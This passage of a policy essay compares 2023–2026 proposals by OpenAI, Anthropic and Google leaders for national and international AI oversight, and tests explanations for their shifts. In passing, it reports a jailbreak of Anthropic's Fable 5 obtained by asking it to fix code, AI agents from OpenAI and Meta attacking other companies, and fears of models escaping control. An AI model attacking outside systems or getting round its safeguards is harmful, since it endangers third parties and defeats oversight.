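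The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would cover any project above its threshold, whether or not the developer planned a release, so its inspectors could visit the company that uses its model only internally. The review Hassabis proposed would begin only when a company planned a release. His body might not see anything from this company until the successor was nearly ready, after the dangerous model had helped to build it.

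Anthropic's framework falls between the two. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that was substantially riskier than the ones they sold. If the company started using the model the day after publishing a report, the public might not hear about it for almost six months. The framework refers to models that developers "deploy internally", but it does not say whether the agency could ban those deployments too. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would settle this by letting the government stop training and internal use as well.

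Release is a fairly sensible trigger for this kind of danger, because a terrorist cannot get help from a model that nobody outside the company can use. A spy or an employee could still copy the model's files, which is why Anthropic would require security across the whole development process. Release is a poor trigger if the model might escape control, or if each model's dangerous abilities carry over to a more capable successor.

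A training trigger has its own drawbacks. It would send outside inspectors into a company that has no product yet and may never have one. They would see valuable research and have to judge unfinished models whose abilities could change within weeks.

### Market access as the penalty, or inspection as the right?

A company that sells AI to Americans has a strong reason to obey a body that can keep it out of the American market. The US government used a similar threat without a new institution in June 2026, when it placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. TechCentral reports that, by Anthropic's account, Amazon researchers had got around a safeguard in Fable 5 by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same.

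An American company that defied the forum or the standards body might therefore still face an export-control order. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave the power to issue such orders in place, although an agreed test might have settled whether the flaw in Fable 5 was serious before anyone shut the model down.

The Chinese company has much less to lose, because it gives its model away and could publish the weights from a server in China. Hassabis would apply his rules to models from any country. But even if a download counted as deployment in the United States, somebody would have to stop Americans from downloading the files. The rules would be easier to enforce against an American cloud company that offered the model to its customers.

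OpenAI's blueprint includes a smaller measure of this kind. Federal agencies would ban frontier systems from government devices unless they had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and would not buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. This would protect the government's own systems, and the developer might lose some customers, but it would not stop a terrorist who had a copy of the model from using it.

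Anthropic's framework might not cover the Chinese company even if it applied to foreign companies. A start-up with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. Anthropic says capability thresholds may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 could in principle forbid publication of the model while its developer still held the only copies. But inspectors would need China's permission to enter, and the founders did not explain how to get it.

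### Can a US-led body reach Chinese developers?

The main criticism of the 2026 designs is that Chinese developers might not take part. TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how his proposed body would make developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, disagrees with the approach itself. He argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, and he released his latest model as open source.

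China also offered other countries an alternative after the G7 lunch in June, when it called for a global AI organisation open to every country, according to ITPro. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build a separate set of institutions. If it succeeds, a Chinese developer could get approval from them and ignore the American tests.

Supporters of a US-led body reply that other countries will join to get access to American technology and customers. Altman's forum and Amodei's coalition both rely on this incentive. Amodei would eventually admit countries that are not natural allies if they met the coalition's standards. Hassabis also expects developers to want the status of a Frontier Lab, which he described to Axios as a "prestige kind of asset".

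Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist as a precedent for this kind of pressure. A Chinese company that wants to sell to foreign banks or hospitals might similarly seek an American certificate if those customers began asking for one.

The incentive is weakest for the published model. A financial blacklist hurts because banks need to do business with one another, but someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. The American offer could persuade China's government to restrain the company, but only if Beijing wanted what was offered and found the terms of joining acceptable.

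OpenAI has given different accounts of whether China could join. On 13 May 2026, Chris Lehane said that the United States could use its lead to "build something up globally" and that China might take part, according to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Five weeks later, after the G7 lunch, he described the forum as one for democratic countries. At the lunch, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis urged Western powers to work together so that democracies would continue to dominate AI, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). China is unlikely to join a body with that aim.

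A narrower agreement might do more good in this case. The Chinese government could forbid a company in China to publish a dangerous model, and a pandemic would threaten China too. But three weeks before the launch, only the company's own testers know what the model can do. None of the 2026 designs would reliably get that information to anyone abroad in time to stop publication.

### Would the rest of the world accept it?

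A US-led body also needs the cooperation of countries that have no frontier company. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that Amodei's coalition would lack verification and legitimacy. He says inspectors must be able to go where the dangers are, even if their governments do not trust each other, and people who have to follow rules should help write them. He notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of AI's benefits, although many have weak health systems and would suffer badly from an engineered disease.

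TechCentral makes a similar complaint about Hassabis's plan, that it gives African governments no voice in the body that would decide which models reach their markets. Allies have doubts as well. The Associated Press reported that President Macron appealed at the G7 summit for cooperation among democracies but said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case that cooperation broke down.

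Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards for testing and reporting. Eventually a body with wider support than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would be fairer than an American body, but he acknowledges that inspections are very hard to agree on. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, ending a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start early on AI. The episode also shows that wide membership is not enough to produce inspectors, since nearly every country belongs to the convention.

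Legitimacy would matter most after the Chinese company had published its model. No regulator could recall the copies, so governments would have to make the virus harder to produce. Anthropic's framework recommends that companies making DNA to order screen each request for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. A terrorist turned away in one country could still order from a company in another that did not screen, so this defence depends on cooperation from many of the countries that have no vote under the 2026 designs.

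## What explains the shifts?

The executives mostly attribute their changes of position to AI's progress. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" over the previous few months. In September, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open* (2026) that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had not endorsed before. No leader of the five companies is known to have said that he changed his position to please a president or investors, but few executives would admit to doing so. Observers infer such motives from what the companies stand to gain.

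Dates help to check both kinds of account, because a cause has to come before its effect. Comparing the companies also helps, because an event that affected all five in the same way cannot by itself explain why they reacted differently.

| Date | Events | Positions taken |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ChatGPT is six months old | OpenAI's founders propose an international agency |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days | |
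| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever leaves OpenAI | Altman supports an agency on a podcast days earlier |
| July 2024 | US election campaign | Altman calls for a coalition led by the United States |
| January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Amodei defends chip controls |
| March to May 2025 | White House asks for ideas on AI dominance | OpenAI proposes voluntary testing; Altman opposes approval before release |
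| January and February 2026 | Davos and New Delhi meetings | Hassabis returns to CERN and Altman to the IAEA |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model causes alarm over hacking | OpenAI suggests a global body that includes China |
| 8 to 10 June 2026 | Trump has just issued an order on voluntary testing | Altman wants an international organisation; Amodei wants a federal power to block models |
| 12 June 2026 | Washington restricts two Anthropic models | |
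| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Altman and Hassabis publish their plans |
| September to November 2026 | OpenAI pauses training; Anthropic postpones it | Amodei asks for a slower pace, then for a law; Altman and Brockman propose limits on capability |

### Did Washington change their minds?

If Donald Trump's election turned the companies against global oversight, we would expect them to have dropped the idea after November 2024 and not raised it again while he was in office. We would also expect the companies that most needed the government's goodwill to have changed their positions the most.

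The record for 2025 fits this explanation fairly well. After J. D. Vance's speech in Paris, OpenAI asked for a voluntary scheme, and Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic fits less well because it kept asking for tighter chip controls and government testing.

But Altman had switched from advocating an inspectorate to advocating a coalition in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said he was grateful for what the White House and Congress were doing but did not see enough "seriousness". He was asking the government then in office to do more, though he may have been preparing for a Trump victory, with the election little more than three months away.

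The return of global proposals in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because Trump was still president and his officials still rejected global governance. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes. The following week, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still asking the United States to lead global standards for frontier and self-improving AI.

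But the administration had become somewhat more receptive. According to Axios, it had favoured a hands-off approach until the alarm over Mythos, and Hassabis described its response to his plan as "very positive". Axios reported in July that officials privately admitted they could not leave the companies entirely alone. This may help explain why Hassabis published when he did, after months of private briefings, but not why Altman brought up the IAEA in New Delhi in February, before the alarm.

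### China and the DeepSeek shock

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. If rivalry with China was the main cause of the shifts, companies should have turned away from global oversight around then, and those that sold access to closed models should have reacted most strongly, because DeepSeek's model was free to download.

DeepSeek can't explain Altman's call for a coalition, which came six months before most Americans had heard of the company. Both he and Amodei were already worried about China. Altman was suggesting at the time that sensitive chips, training data and code should stay in the United States, according to The Decoder. Amodei's first recommendation to the Senate, in July 2023, concerned the chip supply chain.

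The companies used DeepSeek as a new example to support what they already wanted. Anthropic told the White House that the answers DeepSeek's R1 model gave about biological weapons showed the need for testing. Meta told the White House that restricting American open models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Since the two companies cited DeepSeek in support of opposite requests, it is unlikely to have determined either of them.

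OpenAI's statements about China in 2026 seem to have depended more on the audience than on the state of the AI race. In May, as Trump arrived in Beijing, Lehane was open to including China in a US-led body. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reported that the body might resemble the IAEA and link the Commerce Department's testing centre with safety institutes abroad. By the G7 lunch five weeks later, Lehane was describing a forum for democracies, though China cannot have gained much ground in the race in that time.

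Rivalry can also be a reason to negotiate. Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder and might involve a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

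He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast progress would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He had worried about China since 2023, so that worry alone cannot explain why he became more interested in such agreements in 2026.

### Investors and share offerings

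Commercial pressure could make a company less willing to accept limits, because investors want it to grow. This pressure should be strongest just before a company goes public. A large company might also welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford, a form of regulatory capture. Together these predictions fit almost any behaviour, so it is better to test them separately.

OpenAI asked for weaker rules as its business grew. It supported licences in 2023 and a voluntary scheme in 2025. Later in 2025 it adopted a structure that made it easier to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had already taken billions of dollars from Microsoft when its founders proposed an international agency, so commercial pressure did not prevent the proposal.

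In 2026 Anthropic asked for a government power to block its products, called for slower progress and postponed training its next model, the opposite of what the growth argument predicts. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, and it was preparing to sell shares as early as that autumn, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A company in this position has good reason to reassure investors.

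The warnings could also be advertising, because an AI that needs its own regulator sounds worth paying for. This is difficult to rule out. But OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety, and a company using warnings to attract investors would presumably want to sell them shares.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* offered a kinder interpretation in June. It noted that both companies expected to list their shares that year, after which duties to shareholders might crowd out safety, and read their statements as a plea for someone else to take control before then. Altman and Pachocki (2026) come close to saying so themselves in *Built for broad benefit*. They wanted shared standards and an international organisation partly because the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

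Each company's business seems a better guide to the kind of rules it prefers than to when it asked for them. Microsoft wanted countries to accept one another's approvals, which would help it sell software worldwide. Meta objected to controls on open models while it was giving its own away. These interests help explain why the companies disagreed, but they lasted for years, so they cannot explain sudden changes in position.

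### Did the people who wanted oversight leave?

This explanation applies mainly to OpenAI. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and some of the directors who had voted against him then left. Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, left the company in May 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced a new safety board after angering staff by dismantling the old one (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

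Altman published his article on the coalition two months after Sutskever left, so the departure may have influenced him. But he still supported an international agency on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, six months after the board fight. If the old directors had been holding him to that position, he would probably have abandoned it sooner. His co-author Greg Brockman also stayed, and the two wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence in November 2026.

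The departures do not explain why OpenAI returned to the idea either. Altman and Pachocki wrote on 8 June 2026 that the company had "long believed" in an eventual international organisation, and that one of the organisation's goals should be to make a coordinated slowdown possible. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, added the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board in September. That was too late to explain the June statement, but it is some evidence against a steady loss of people who care about safety.

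At Meta the people who left, Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun, had opposed strong oversight, and Mark Zuckerberg, who makes the decisions, stayed.

Departures can also put pressure on the people who remain. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned about the danger of AI. Amodei, Altman and others made their call for a slower pace soon afterwards, according to ABC News. Coxon may have influenced when they spoke, but the employees' letter in July had already shown that many people in the industry wanted the same thing.

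### What the models did

If growing capabilities caused the change, the strongest proposals should have come after visible evidence of danger. The companies that saw this evidence first, in their own labs, should also have been the first to change their positions.

Much of the 2026 record fits the explanation that advances in AI changed leaders' positions. In early June, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development around the world "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Gizmodo reported that the company based this view on internal evidence that AI was starting to help build its own successors. On 10 June, Amodei cited Mythos as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance.

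Amodei's explanation is that he didn't ask for binding rules earlier because the dangers had not yet taken shape. This is plausible but also convenient. He had asked the Senate for compulsory tests in July 2023, then spent the next two years asking for much less.

Later in the summer, OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face by pausing some of its training for two weeks and keeping some of its largest training runs on hold while it improved monitoring and isolation. According to Kahn, the company also acted because its unreleased Astra model, which had not taken part in the attack, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slower pace in September.

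But the attack cannot have caused the proposals of early summer. Altman published his Financial Times article on 1 July, ten days before the attack began, and Hassabis published his essay on 14 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Hassabis's renewed interest in a CERN for AI in January and Altman's remark about the IAEA in February also came before the alarm over Mythos. The incidents made later proposals more urgent and more demanding, but Altman and Hassabis had already returned to international ideas.

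Company leaders drew different lessons from AI incidents. An incident can persuade someone that AI is dangerous without persuading them that an international agency would make it safer. One of Meta's models had hacked another company by August, yet Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown the following month. He had argued for years that spreading AI widely was the best protection.

### The order of 12 June 2026

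On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that placed its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. The company needed a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign citizen inside it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement covered its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

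An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, that is, got around its safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the new models. The official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its defences.

Anthropic understood that the complaint concerned Fable 5. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which extracts some information in a particular case, from a universal one, which opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic said the technique that worried the government had uncovered only a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, hardly any company could release a new frontier model.

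The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This is a kind of regulation by private negotiation. The newspaper called the restrictions the first major case of the United States applying export controls directly to AI models, having previously used them on chips and hardware.

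The order of 12 June does not explain the leaders' support for regulation, because that support came first. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered Amodei's essay on 10 June. Altman and Pachocki had called for an international organisation on 8 June, and Lehane had done so in May. Hassabis had been briefing officials about his standards body for months.

Milder conflict with the government could still have contributed. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Trump had issued his executive order on voluntary testing earlier in June. This may be why Amodei, in his essay, asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

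The order probably had more influence on what the companies emphasised afterwards. Five days later, Lehane told reporters that he hoped common standards would help secure "ongoing and continued access" to frontier models, according to Semafor. In his 1 July article, Altman then made access the reward for joining his forum. He said of the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

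Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call", although neither measure had targeted Google. Britain began to study how losing access to the best American models would affect its economy, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn cites. The order therefore gave foreign governments a reason to want an agreement on access, which Altman was now offering.

### What do people mean by regulatory capture?

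The accusation of regulatory capture can mean that a company wants heavy rules to burden its competitors or that it works to keep the rules weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly worried that capture would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them pointed to agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems officials discuss.

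David Sacks is worried about heavy rules. In August 2026 he again accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win regulation that only it can easily follow. He called Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. He also thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

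Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or training spending, or covered only the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing power, but he wanted rules that left room for open models.

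Amodei's argument is stronger than Sacks's for now. Anthropic's June framework exempts smaller companies, and for the companies it covers, an outside test costs little compared with training the model. But the capability thresholds that Anthropic may favour later could cover small companies and open-source developers, which would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, also disagreed with Sacks. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he accepted that large chains find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a frontier AI developer, unlike a restaurant, may need a billion dollars' worth of chips.

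Sacks's view has influenced policy. According to Axios, he ensured that Trump's June executive order on testing avoided a licensing regime, to prevent regulatory capture by the biggest laboratories. But within days the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one of those laboratories, without publishing a standard for meeting it.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the leading American laboratories a "cartel" in September, has long been sceptical of warnings about human extinction. In June 2023, he considered such debates a waste of the public's attention (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*).

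Gomez also has a commercial interest. According to Fortune (2026), Cohere is one of the few prominent AI developers outside the United States and China. It would benefit if governments became wary of American suppliers. On the day of the G7 lunch, which he attended, Gomez (2026) warned that nations were "dangerously dependent on a handful of big tech companies". The recent June order was a strong example of that danger. Gomez and Amodei could both be right despite their companies' interests.

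A cartel normally limits output to keep prices high. An agreement to slow AI development would also limit its members' output, so the two could look much the same from outside. Altman defended coordination as a way to gain time for safety, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Days before Gomez's post, Lehane had written that safety rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories and exempt start-ups. He argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier laboratories now largely write their own rules.

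Lehane makes a good case for a public regulator but a poor one for a body run by the companies themselves. In the same post he supported creating industry standards "with or without government support". Gomez's charge is therefore strongest against the private Standards Authority that the three companies were planning. Government supervision and published reasons for any slowdown would address most of it.

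In September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the warnings "irresponsible" and signalled that he thought they were part of a coordinated campaign, CNA reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had in fact been privately discussing a standards body, but that does not show that their leaders invented the danger. Huang also has a large financial stake, since most AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips and slower AI development could reduce demand for them.

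Amodei had already answered a similar complaint in August, when the investor Gavin Baker accused him of turning the public against AI. Amodei said the industry had "a crisis of trust" that cheerful marketing would not solve. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

### "Regulatory nihilism"

OpenAI faced the opposite accusation in April 2026, when it published a 13-page paper on the economic effects of superintelligence. The paper proposed public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and other large reforms. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He meant that reforms on this scale would require an enormous political effort, and that a company could promote them while avoiding any rule that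 might pass.

OpenAI had called the paper a starting point that others should challenge and improve. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a UN technology office, thought it deserved attention as a way of setting the agenda. She also warned that the proposals would let OpenAI operate freely under limits it had largely helped to define. That kind of influence is close to the agenda-setting that most of Wei and Ezell's experts described.

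Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, found the paper more concrete than its predecessors and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation. Brockman was its largest donor, and Lehane was thought to be a force behind it. The committee had campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI now counts among the laws it has supported.

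Calvin had also accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics of its position on California's SB 53, partly by using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext. OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode.

Later events only partly support Leicht's charge of nihilism. Two months after the paper, OpenAI published a detailed plan for compulsory testing, and in September it asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before the end of the session. Both actions count against the charge. But the testing plan would not let the government block a model, and a company's policy papers mean less if its executives pay to defeat the politicians who write such laws.

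### What would tell sincerity from strategy?

A company loses nothing by supporting regulation that never arrives. An act is better evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would be unwilling to do it. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence because the government had requested it. Other acts are more informative, though all have more than one possible explanation.

| Act in 2026 | Cost to the company | Other possible reason |
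|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Lost time against its rivals | Its agents had just attacked another company |
| OpenAI postpones its share offering | A later chance to raise money | Investors might have offered less after the incidents |
| OpenAI endorses four more California bills | New duties, including audits of chatbots for children | The legislature had already passed them |
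| Anthropic still supports a power to block models after the June order | More power for a government that had just shut down its products | A law might restrain officials better than export controls do |
| Anthropic delays training its next model from November to January | Lost time against its rivals | OpenAI had also paused, so the risk of falling behind was smaller |

Anthropic's response to the June order is especially useful evidence of its motives because it came on the evening the company had to switch off its models. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and asked only for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If it had supported this power merely because it expected to escape it, it would have had good reason to reconsider then.

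OpenAI's endorsements are weaker evidence because they came too late to affect the text of the bills. One bill sets up a process for approving independent safety assessors, another regulates AI auditors, and the others cover children's chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI could still help persuade Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, to sign them.

Lobbying records are another test. American companies must report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they discuss, but not whether they support or oppose those bills. Political donations are easier to interpret. Brockman donated to a committee that opposed Bores, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

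These acts are evidence that the companies took the dangers seriously, and that Anthropic wanted binding national rules. They are much weaker evidence of the companies' views on an international agency. Stronger evidence of support for one might be lobbying Congress for a treaty, or letting foreign inspectors stop a release. Anthropic did let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the institute had no power to prevent the launch.
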